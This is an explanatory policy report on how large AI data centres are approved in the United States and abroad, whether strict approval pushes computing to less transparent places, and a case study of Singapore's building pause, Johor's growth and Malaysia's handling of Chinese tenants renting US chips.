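# Strict approval or fast construction for large AI data centres, and the risk that computing moves to less transparent places

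## How large data centres are approved, and why computing might move

A data centre is a building full of computers that store information or run software for people elsewhere. The largest ones now under construction serve artificial intelligence. They are usually campuses, groups of buildings on one site that an operator runs as a single facility, and often draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Some developers are planning campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a June 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on such sites that year, about 2 percent of US GDP. Many governments now treat "strategic compute", meaning enough computing capacity to train or run the most capable AI models, as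 a national asset.

A large data centre needs approval from planning boards, environmental agencies, electricity regulators and, for sites abroad, export-control officials before anyone can build it, power it or supply it with chips. These approvals, or gates, protect the neighbours' air, water and electricity bills and give residents a say. Critics of strict gates argue that when a data centre is refused, the computing moves elsewhere, perhaps to a place where outsiders can see less of it or where the same capacity takes longer to build. That is a claim about what firms do, and it could be true of only some gates.

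### The gates in order

The United States has no federal statute for approving data centres as such, according to Ungovr's *United States*, a guide to data-centre law. State and local governments would decide whether a one-gigawatt campus could be sited on farmland, and federal law would apply only to particular effects of the project, such as engine exhaust or stormwater.

The first step is land use approval, in which a county board or city council decides whether to rezone the land. This takes some months if nobody objects and can take a year or more if people do. The hearing is public, but firms and officials often negotiate sites, tax incentives and infrastructure in confidence before residents hear of the project. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) describes this pattern after matching 2,191 projects to local policy records. In 15 counties where local reporters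 gave the date of a coming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was 12 days. Timing matters because issued permits give the developer rights under the rules then in force. After that, residents tend to argue about the project's terms rather than whether it should be built.

Environmental review can run at the same time. The main federal requirement is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), under which federal agencies must study a project's effects before they approve it. NEPA applies only when a project needs federal approval or funding, for example a permit to fill a wetland, so a campus on private land may avoid it entirely. The studies are public. In 2023 Congress limited the shorter kind of study to one year and the full one to two, with extensions allowed, and a permitting law of December 2026 is the latest federal attempt to speed up the process. The Congressional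 Research Service (2025), which does research for Congress, notes that state requirements may cover more of a data centre's energy infrastructure than federal approvals do. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, also lists endangered-species consultation and water-discharge permits among the federal requirements for projects that affect those resources.

A campus of this size also needs an air permit, because it keeps a large fleet of diesel generators for blackouts and may have on-site generation, meaning power plants beside the data centre that supply it without waiting for a grid connection. State or district air agencies decide whether to grant the permit under the federal Clean Air Act. A small source of pollution can get one in months, but for a major source the Act gives the agency a year from a complete application, and construction has to wait for the permit. Of all the approvals, this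 one probably produces the most useful public record, because the application lists the engines and turbines, which reveal the size of the site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, uses air, water and building permits to follow how fast campuses grow.

Outsiders can also fight these permits in court. In June 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency left data-centre rules to states and communities. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that this might make citizen suits more common. In these suits, private parties enforce the clean air and water acts. Another firm's survey, Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), found that such suits were already raising new questions and that much of the litigation was still pending.

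Grid connection is the slow step. It includes both the approval and the physical works a site needs to draw power from the public network. The local utility and the regional grid operator decide on it under state and federal regulators. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, write that a large data centre takes one to two years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. They cite waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia and reported queues of more than a decade in the United Kingdom. The widely circulated median of five years for 2023, quoted in the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), almost certainly describes power plants joining the grid, so it is a poor guide to waits for data centres. Utilities tend to publish totals for their queues but not the customers' names. In June 2026 federal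 regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to examine their rules for large loads, which the law firm McGuireWoods calls a big step forward with much more to come.

A developer can join the grid queue on the first day and pursue the other approvals at the same time, so the longest one largely sets the timeline. If the substation is five years away, a zoning decision that comes six months sooner won't speed up the project, and one that comes six months later may not delay it. Developers care about time to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity for the chips. Epoch AI's measure starts when construction does, so it leaves out most of the approval stage. Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power, which makes their schedule depend more on the air permit. Pacifico Energy has its permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in Texas and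 expects to deliver the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, according to Construction Owners' *Pacifico Energy Wins Permit for 7.65 GW GW Ranch Power Campus*.

The same campus built abroad faces the host country's versions of all these approvals and also needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship controlled AI chips to a foreign buyer or site. For American chips, the US Commerce Department decides together with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gave them 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, but a licence for a very large site can depend on diplomacy and take much longer. The application can proceed during construction, since the chips are installed last. US law keeps the application's contents confidential, which makes this the least public of the five approvals. The licensing requirement also has a wide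 reach. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

### Which computing can move

An AI model can be trained thousands of kilometres from its users, because nobody is waiting for a response during training and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy anywhere over fibre. The chips in a training run have to sit close together, though, because they constantly exchange data. Training also needs the largest sites. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expected frontier training to require 5-gigawatt data centres by 2028. Using a finished model, known as inference, is more sensitive to distance because a person or a machine is waiting for the response.

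Qu and colleagues modelled the world's grids, gas pipelines and fibre routes to see what would happen if developers moved computation to where power is plentiful instead of moving electricity to the computers. They allow an interactive service 100 milliseconds for a round trip, which limits how far a data centre can be from its users. Processing takes 5 milliseconds, leaving 95 for travel. Light in fibre needs about 0.010 milliseconds per kilometre there and back, and cables run about 1.2 times the direct distance, so each kilometre of direct distance takes about 0.012 milliseconds and the limit is about 7,900 kilometres. By this estimate, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could serve London but not Washington. The model keeps 5 percent of computing local, such as robot control and safety-critical autonomous systems. It lets a quarter of the work on AI-type servers run at any distance, and the rest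 can move within the 100-millisecond limit.

In the results, 10 to 15 percent of data centre capacity worldwide is still waiting for a connection in 2030 if countries only expand their own energy systems. Shifting computation brings more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online. Nearly nine-tenths of what moves comes from the United States and Europe. If demand grows slowly, Canada takes 46.7 percent of the relocated capacity and Norway 17.8 percent. If demand grows fast, the good sites in Canada and the Nordic countries fill up, Canada's share drops to 29.3 percent, and the Middle East takes over 40 percent of what leaves European sites. So a cost-minimising planner would send computing first to places where outsiders can learn a good deal about a facility and challenge it, and to the Gulf mainly when good sites in those places run short.

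However, this is a planner's model that leaves out energy security and data security. Qu and colleagues also say the gains depend on governments removing barriers to data flows and cross-border building. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that firms no longer place facilities mainly by closeness to users and now cluster them where energy, grids and policy are favourable. Even so, over nine-tenths of projected capacity is still in the Asia-Pacific, North America and Western Europe.

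### The relocation argument

Relocation, in the strict sense, is capacity that a firm builds elsewhere because a gate stopped or delayed it. Growth that would have happened in the other place anyway does not count. The argument that strict gates backfire through relocation needs five things to be true together:

1. The gate binds: without it, the campus would have gone ahead at home.
2. The work can move.
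3. Another place can build sooner than the gated one.
4. That place is less transparent.
5. The loss from moving outweighs whatever the gate protects.

People with quite different worries make the case that computing might move. In the Roll Call opinion piece *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former US senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad fear for America's position in the AI race. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI), argues that local opposition and a strained grid are pushing Silicon Valley to explore building abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates competing for the business. It cites polling in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent of Americans in four months. From the left, Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They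 Go?*, expects firms to look to a more pliant Latin America. The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, reports a longer-term worry in Washington that American firms will build in the Gulf what they might have built at home. Companies make the case too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI telling a British government consultation that investment in AI infrastructure will flow to jurisdictions whose rules encourage AI development. Companies that want lighter rules have an obvious reason to say this, though it may still be true.

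Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is the most systematic critic of this argument, though he or she writes about AI safety rules, not building permits. Abiri rejects the "low drag assumption", the belief that oversight slows development so much that a country must give it up to stay ahead. Abiri cites China, supposedly the unregulated rival, which has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 that delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri attributes Europe's lag in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy than to its digital rules. Another example is American drug regulation, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and approvals rose. Abiri grants that badly designed rules do harm, and estimates that the Dodd-Frank banking law costs more than $50 billion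 a year.

The drug example applies best to data centres because it also concerns approval that is required before going ahead. It suggests that fixed deadlines and enough staff can speed up approval without weakening the review. The rest of the reply is mostly about whether regulated firms still innovate. That applies less well, because a chatbot developer can do its compliance work while it keeps developing, whereas a campus can't be built without a permit. The reply therefore weakens the general claim that rules drive investment away, but leaves open the narrower claim that a developer who can't get a permit for a particular campus will build it elsewhere.

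American evidence that restrictions prevent data centres from being built is weak. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, many of them moratoria (temporary stops on approving new data centres), and New York's governor has ordered a moratorium for the largest sites, according to AGC's contractors' guide, *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*. Miklian found that construction had started on 16 percent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, against 47 percent of other projects. But most of the restricted projects were new and had had little time to start. After adjusting for announcement date and project size, the gap is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more. Ten of the 24 restricted projects that developers cancelled were recorded as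 cancelled before the restriction was adopted.

Miklian writes that many projects have stopped or relocated, and that tracking the firms' later proposals would show where they look next. That research has still to be done. A firm that says it will build elsewhere may also be bargaining. Earlier research that Miklian cites found that American states and cities often paid incentives for location decisions firms had already made.

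Building elsewhere is not always faster. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellations, at 12 percent of the projects in their review and at 30 percent of those in Malaysia. A firm's home government can also try to stop it from building abroad. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to bar American firms from building AI data centres abroad. A firm would choose a slower site only if it had been refused approval at home or if the wait at home had grown even longer, so the warning about slower construction elsewhere applies only in those cases.

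### When a firm would move, and how to count it

A firm's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let V be the value of each month saved, M the number of months saved, and C the extra cost of moving. The firm moves if

V × M > C.

In Qu and colleagues' slow-growth scenario, a data centre costs an average of $17.7 per watt, excluding chips, if it stays where demand is and generates its own power, and $9.6 if developers can choose sites worldwide. For a gigawatt, that is $17.7 billion against $9.6 billion, so C is minus $8.1 billion and the firm should move even if it saves no time. Firms have not left Virginia en masse, so either the model leaves out large costs of moving or firms put a high value on staying. Customers, staff, tax deals and political risk could all help explain this.

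Suppose the building costs $9.6 billion in either place, and its owner expects to earn that back evenly over ten years, or $80 million a month. Avoiding a six-month moratorium is then worth $480 million, or 5 percent of the price of the building, and fairly modest moving costs would use that up. Avoiding a five-year wait for the grid is worth $4.8 billion, half the price of the building. The assumed $80 million is low, because the owner also has to earn back the cost of the chips, which is more than that of the building. A higher V makes every delay a stronger reason to move, but a long grid queue remains a much stronger reason than a short pause. M is the delay avoided minus the time that the new site's own gates will take.

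Measuring the outcome requires a relocation rate, which is the capacity built elsewhere because of an approval requirement divided by the capacity the requirement stopped at home. Suppose a county refuses 1,000 megawatts, and developers build 600 of them in the next county, 150 abroad and 250 nowhere. The rate is 75 percent overall and 15 percent abroad. Someone worried about local air would look at the overall rate, and someone worried about foreign control of strategic compute would look at the rate abroad. Whether the 250 unbuilt megawatts count as a loss or a success depends on whether one wants more computing. If 100 of the 150 megawatts abroad would have been built there anyway, the true rate abroad is 5 percent. This correction is missing from most public arguments. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, blamed energy limits and burdensome rules for American data centre deals in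 the Gulf before most of today's local restrictions existed, so at least those restrictions cannot explain the deals.

Economists have studied the same question about factories for decades. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Effects between neighbouring places can be large, though. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties that failed federal air standards, and so came under stricter rules, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that output will have moved to the cleaner counties, and a relative comparison counts such a move twice, as a loss in one place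 and a gain in the other. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found modest relocation abroad under the same law. Regulated American multinationals raised their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, and the heavily regulated ones did not turn disproportionately to developing countries.

Averages like these hide differences between industries. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the cost of pollution rules affected American imports more in industries that can move easily. High freight costs, expensive plants and clustering near suppliers and rivals all hold an industry in place. Cement is expensive to transport because it is heavy, whereas a data centre sends its output over fibre-optic cable. Miklian describes a data centre's location as far more interchangeable than that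 of most large projects. Data centres will therefore probably respond more to regulation than the average factory until construction begins. After that, a building worth billions, with a substation attached, is very hard to move.

### What "transparent" can mean

A transparent jurisdiction is one where outsiders can learn who runs a data centre, what it consumes and who uses it, and can challenge its approval. A jurisdiction may allow some of these but not others, so people who call a place opaque may mean different things.

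Public permits in the United States give a lot of detail about a data centre's engines and buildings, but less about its electricity use. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Offutt, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would authorise two federal agencies to collect data on each centre's annual consumption. These limited records and the confidential negotiations over sites make the United States less open than people usually assume when they warn that strict approval could move computing to less transparent places.

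Another is legal access: whether a regulator can demand documents, inspect the building or order something to stop. A state can claim authority over data centres on its own territory, and also over its own companies wherever they operate. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres overseas, which is true of the first kind of authority. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the reach of the second. American firms ran 18 percent of the 775 projects outside the United States, but these were larger and made up 48 percent of the investment. Among AI projects the shares were 27 and 56 percent. Chinese firms ran 8 percent of all projects and 5 percent of the investment, probably an underestimate because China publishes so little. The United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity on its own territory.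 Adding 48 percent of the remainder gives about 76 percent, the share on which the study suggests Washington could have a legal claim.

That figure is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, the data end in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. A claim is also weaker than control, since the host state has one too and the company may resist. Still, such claims mean that a campus moved abroad can remain subject to its home country's law, and that a campus built at home by a foreign operator may answer to two governments, so the effect of relocation can depend as much on who runs the new site as on where it is.

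The last meaning is knowledge of who uses the chips. Customers rent computing remotely, so a planning file can describe every generator on a site in Virginia without identifying whose model is training there. The operator knows more, at least about who pays. Richardson and colleagues, following earlier work, suggest that operators could keep such records and help governments enforce rules on AI companies. An American operator abroad might then be easier to question about its tenants than an unidentified one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, accordingly argues in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that the question is which assets and workloads can sit in which jurisdictions and under what conditions, not simply whether to build abroad.

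Since 2019, governments from Singapore to Memphis have tried strict and fast approval of data centres, in what amount to rough experiments. Each case raises four questions: whether the approval process stopped any projects, where the computing capacity went, whether that place was less transparent or slower to build in, and whether the capacity would have gone there anyway.

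## Singapore's building pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, in small amounts and on strict terms. Meanwhile Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, went from almost no data centres to more than a gigawatt in operation. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes Johor as the overwhelming beneficiary of the pause and puts the benefit at $35 billion. The order of events fits the relocation argument, but most of Johor's capacity opened after the pause had ended, during the AI boom, so developers would probably have built some of it without the pause.

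### Why Singapore stopped, and what it let back in

The Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) attributed the pause to the land, water and energy that data centres use and to the country's climate commitments. According to Mingtiandi, a property news site, the sector was on course to take a double-digit share of national power capacity. The pause covered only new projects. Developers still finished some projects and expansions that were already under way, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

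Singapore probably had a little under a gigawatt of data centre capacity when the pause began, though this estimate relies on later counts. BeBeez reports 1,072 megawatts of live capacity in January, apparently of 2025. Nearly all of that must have been approved before the pause, because the first awards after it came in July 2023 and data centres take years to build. Young (2026), in *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*, reports more than 1.6 gigawatts for September 2026. Too few new projects had approval to explain the increase, so the two figures probably count different things.

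DatacenterDynamics reported that officials outlined the new terms to industry leaders at a closed-door online meeting in January 2022. They planned a pilot round of up to 60 megawatts. Global Compliance News (2022) lists the proposed limits: at most three winners, each with 10 to 30 megawatts and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. PUE is the electricity a facility draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a value of 1.3 means cooling and other overheads add 30 percent. Applicants also needed the Platinum grade of Green Mark, Singapore's rating for green buildings, according to the *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which ran the round with EDB.

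In July 2023 the agencies awarded about 80 megawatts, more than planned, to four operators: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. EDB (2023) promised more capacity for AI soon, but the next round opened only in December 2025, with 200 megawatts on offer, according to the law firm Mallesons' note *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*.

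*Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia each received 50 megawatts in August 2026, beating more than 16 other proposals. The companies have to use liquid cooling and run at least half of the new capacity on green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into the walls. The agencies will consider within two years whether to hold another round.

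Singapore awarded about 280 megawatts of new data centre capacity in the seven years after the pause began. Equinix, which received an award in 2023, expects to open the resulting building at the end of 2026. For firms that wanted new space in Singapore, the shortage has lasted far longer than the official three-year pause.

### Johor's capacity, year by year

Published figures for Johor's data centre capacity vary widely, mainly because property firms count operating, unfinished and announced sites together. Fortune (2025) reported that capacity rose from 10 megawatts to over 1,500 in the three years to 2024. Most of that can't have been operating, because Johor's operating capacity was only about half of BeBeez's January figure for Singapore, 1,072 megawatts.

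The most useful data series on capacity comes from Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy, and is reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Cushman & Wakefield counts capacity as under construction only when work has started on the site and the operator has announced an opening date. Planned capacity is what an operator has committed to and announced, often without having started work on the site.

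| Period | Operating (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Planned or announced (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 10 | no figure | no figure | Fortune |
| 2023 | 94 | no figure | no figure | Yaacob |
| January 2025 (probable date) | roughly 540 | just over 5,000 with planned | see left | BeBeez |
| Second half of 2025 | about 900 | 315 | about 2,090 | Yaacob |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | Yaacob |

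The operating and planned figures for late 2025 are calculated backwards from the growth rates that Yaacob gives for the following half-year. Johor had almost no capacity when the pause began in 2019, since the 10 megawatts it had in 2021 is the upper limit for that year. The only figure available for 2022 is a count of buildings. Fortune cites about a dozen data centres operating or under construction that year, and more than 40 by early 2025.

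These figures are rough, and other estimates for 2026 vary widely. Ong (2026), in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, reports that JLL, another property consultancy, counted 850 megawatts completed and 1,800 under construction in April. A month later, *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research body AMRO, put existing capacity at only 397 megawatts. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Knight Frank puts Johor's pipeline at 8,542 megawatts, nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's 3,088.

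The gap is even wider for Malaysia as a whole. In November 2026 the trade minister said the country had 117 data centres with a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Only 55 of them were operating (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* repeats JLL's figure of 1,025 megawatts for the whole country at the end of 2025. Using the minister's total to measure what Singapore lost would overstate the loss more than twentyfold.

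Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, is at a much earlier stage than Johor. W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* cites a report that compares Batam's development with Johor's first phase and mentions the island's special economic zone and potential for renewable energy. If the comparison holds, Batam has tens of megawatts in operation, so it attracted far less development than Johor even though it is just as close to Singapore and had the same opportunity after 2019.

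### How much of this the pause explains

Market analysts clearly linked Johor's early growth to Singapore's pause. DC Byte's *Johor* calls the state a spillover market that emerged at the peak of Singapore's moratorium. The research firm's chart sheet, *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), describes an "SG+ strategy" in which firms serve Singapore from next door. Johor's location supports this reading, since a developer who only wanted cheap land and power for AI could have gone to many places in Asia. Choosing a site just over the border suggests that the customers or the network connections were in Singapore.

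The timing gives weaker support to the idea that the pause caused Johor's growth. By 2023, a year after the pause ended, Johor had 94 megawatts in operation, so over 90 percent of the capacity running there now opened later. Some of that capacity resulted from decisions made during the pause. But most of the later buildings were started after Singapore had reopened applications and the AI boom had begun.

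AMRO names that boom as a key driver of data centre construction worldwide and attributes Malaysia's share to physical and geographic advantages. Cushman & Wakefield counts 1,039 megawatts under construction in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, including 437 outside Johor. Many of the projects outside Johor are around Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so overflow from Singapore is a weaker explanation for them.

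Malaysia also attracted operators with available land and power, and with two government agencies that help foreign firms enter the market, according to DC Byte. Reuters describes lower land costs and affordable electricity as part of the region's appeal, and Malaysia's prime minister has complained about data centres located there only for cheap water and energy. Building in Singapore is expensive even for firms with approval. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* cites construction costs of $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo.

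The price of land probably matters little. In April 2026 the developer Digital Edge paid $85 million for about 50 acres in Johor, or $1.7 million an acre, which is small compared with the billions that a full campus costs. Johor has sites of that size for sale with the prospect of a large power supply, and Singapore does not, so the biggest campuses would have gone to Johor under almost any approval policy.

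A rough calculation helps to separate these causes. Suppose Singapore had 1,000 megawatts in 2019 and would have grown by 5 to 10 percent a year with no limits on approvals:

- In the three years of the pause it would have added 160 to 330 megawatts, equal to 14 to 30 percent of what now operates in Johor.
- By 2026 it would have added 410 to 950 megawatts, equal to 37 to 86 percent of what now operates in Johor.
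- Set against everything Cushman & Wakefield counts there, including construction and plans, the same 410 to 950 megawatts come to 10 to 23 percent.

These shares are on the high side because they are based on the assumption that every megawatt Singapore turned away went to Johor, and they leave out the capacity Singapore did add. Growth much above 10 percent a year seems unlikely on an island that was already short of land and power. A reasonable guess is that the pause itself explains about a fifth of Johor's operating capacity, and the tight rationing since 2022 perhaps another fifth. Together they probably explain only a small part of the pipeline. JLL's Sum Chun Kit takes a similar view of the recent growth, telling Nikkei Asia that Johor has "clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market".

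No one can calculate an exact relocation rate, because firms that knew they would be refused during the pause had no reason to apply, so the amount of capacity it stopped in Singapore is unknown. The second allocation round offers a better chance to measure relocation, because researchers could track what the losing bidders build and where. If each of the 16 or more losing proposals asked for 50 megawatts, the agencies turned away at least 800 megawatts in that round.

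In this case, moving to Johor did not slow construction. Epoch AI has reconstructed the history of a campus at Nusajaya, Johor, owned by DayOne, a Singapore-based developer. Land clearing began in June 2023. Two buildings with 50 megawatts were running by the end of 2024, and six buildings with 240 megawatts by January 2026. The campus has since reached 473 megawatts. Equinix won its Singapore allocation a month after land clearing began at Nusajaya, and its Singapore site has not yet opened.

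### What outsiders can learn in each place

Singapore publishes the criteria for its rounds, the winners and the megawatts each receives. The awards do not show which customers will use the computers, unless a customer, such as ByteDance, is itself a bidder. The bill Young describes, which the government introduced in September 2026, would require data centres and cloud providers to hold licences and report to the regulator. Officials would then know more, but the public would learn more only if the regulator published those reports.

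Johor's decisions are harder to follow. A committee of state and federal agencies has vetted applications since June 2024. By that November it had rejected four of 14, mostly because the applicants couldn't show how they would save water and energy, according to the New Straits Times' *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids* (2024). The state occasionally releases totals like these. In July 2025, the national government made the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) responsible for all approvals. MIDA then had no written guideline on how to apply or what documents to send, and a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Implementation of Data Centre Framework* (2025), advised clients to ask the agency directly.

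Most figures on data centres' electricity and water use in Johor are company statements or averages. ZDATA, a Chinese operator, told Reuters that it cools its data centre entirely with treated wastewater. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt facility can use as much water each day as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. Neither is a metered reading for a particular building. Epoch AI dated the Nusajaya buildings by whether they looked complete and by capacity totals that DayOne had published for the whole state, sometimes using archived web pages.

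The government also lacks some information about data centres. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor them. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many graphics processors (the chips used for AI) they are bringing in, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government would have little need for the law if it already had all this information. It does have some, because later that month the trade ministry checked MIDA's records and said that a company on an American blacklist was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia.

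Johor is less transparent than Singapore about data centre approvals, but probably only slightly less transparent about customers. The distinction between approvals and customers matters most to someone who wants to know which AI developers are using the chips.

### Chinese tenants and Malaysia's chip permits

Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced American AI chips directly since 2022. Mustaffa reports that they turned to South-East Asia to rent time on such chips in data centres that held them legally. Reuters lists Tencent and Alibaba among the investors in Johor. An anonymous industry source told Mustaffa that operators in the region had signed up for large amounts of electricity, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that a good part of Johor's planned growth depended on an American export rule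 and had little to do with Singapore's pause.

The best-documented case became public in November 2026. According to Tan, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud computing firm Megaspeed, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The United States then put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced hardware to unauthorised users or uses. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under American export law seriously and welcomes scrutiny. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating.

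Malaysia's rules cover shipping AI chips on to China, but not renting chips in Johor to a Chinese customer. In July 2025 the trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips, or moves them through the country, needs a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases this on a "catch-all" clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires people to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an item that is not on the official control list if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse it. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to that list. A year later Malaysia told the World Trade Organization that the licensing remained in force, and WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) still describes the chips as "unlisted".

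The permit does not apply to a chip that stays in a Johor data centre, whoever rents it, because the chip never crosses the border. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Johari said he could not see which law the government would use to investigate a company that buys processors for use in its own data centres. After the blacklisting, the ministry had MIDA advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies.

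This evidence partly supports the worry that computing will move to less transparent places. It took a newspaper to establish who was using one set of chips in Johor, and the Malaysian government had no rule against the arrangement. But keeping the buildings in Singapore would not by itself have revealed more about who was renting the chips. Megaspeed has its headquarters there, three of the seven blacklisted companies are Singaporean, and Singapore's own allocation rounds gave capacity to a ByteDance consortium.

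### Johor tightens its own approvals

By 2025 Johor had the same worries about water and power that had led Singapore to pause new data centres. In November the state told data centres with water-intensive cooling to wait until 2027 for their water supply, according to W.Media's *Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'* (2025). Days later it said it would stop accepting applications for Tier 1 and Tier 2 facilities. New projects must also pass five stages of vetting, be built in industrial zones and use reclaimed water, according to The Iskandarian's *Johor Limits Approval of Data Centres*. Of the 51 projects the state had approved by then, 17 were operating, 11 were under construction and 23 had not started construction.

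The tier ban is probably less strict than it sounds, because large operators tend to build to the higher tiers anyway. State officials say that lower-tier data centres can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, against about 200,000 for higher-tier ones, but in the industry tiers normally rate how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails. The delay in water supply and the reclaimed-water rule are likely to matter more to a big campus.

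National policy also changed. EdgeProp reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that the government had stopped new applications for data centres unrelated to AI, and that it easily approved those that brought advanced technology. At about the same time, residents in southern Johor were holding the country's first protests against a data centre complex. Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, now requires 30 percent local content. In late November, Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, was still promising that the state would not sacrifice residents' welfare for investment, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026).

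Even so, capacity under construction in Johor nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 315 to 602 megawatts, and vacancy in shared data centres was only 0.7 percent. In October DayOne doubled the financing for its Johor sites by raising another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) from seven banks (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Most projects now under construction were approved before the rules changed, so any effect may take another year or two to show. Cushman & Wakefield expects the rules to slow future approvals somewhat.

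There are early signs that demand is moving beyond Johor. Nicholas Tuan of Savills, a property firm, told Reuters in July 2026 that inquiries for Thailand were increasing, although he still rated Johor among the most stable places to build. Cushman & Wakefield reports that Thailand and Indonesia are taking overflow from established hubs, and counts 859 megawatts under construction in Thailand, not far behind Malaysia. Only part of Thailand's growth is relocation, because the country would have shared in the AI boom anyway.

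Thailand may also be less transparent. Its authorities could permit a data centre as a warehouse, a practice revealed by a complaint in Bangkok, according to *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (Stan, 2026). In September 2026 the government set up four panels to write standards for water, power, sites and environmental protection within a month. Stan and The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) give very different numbers for the projects affected. The halt was also less strict than either headline suggests. According to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026), AFP learned that officials had asked the developers of 49 projects to consider a voluntary pause. The same report puts three approved projects at 913 billion baht, about $27 billion.

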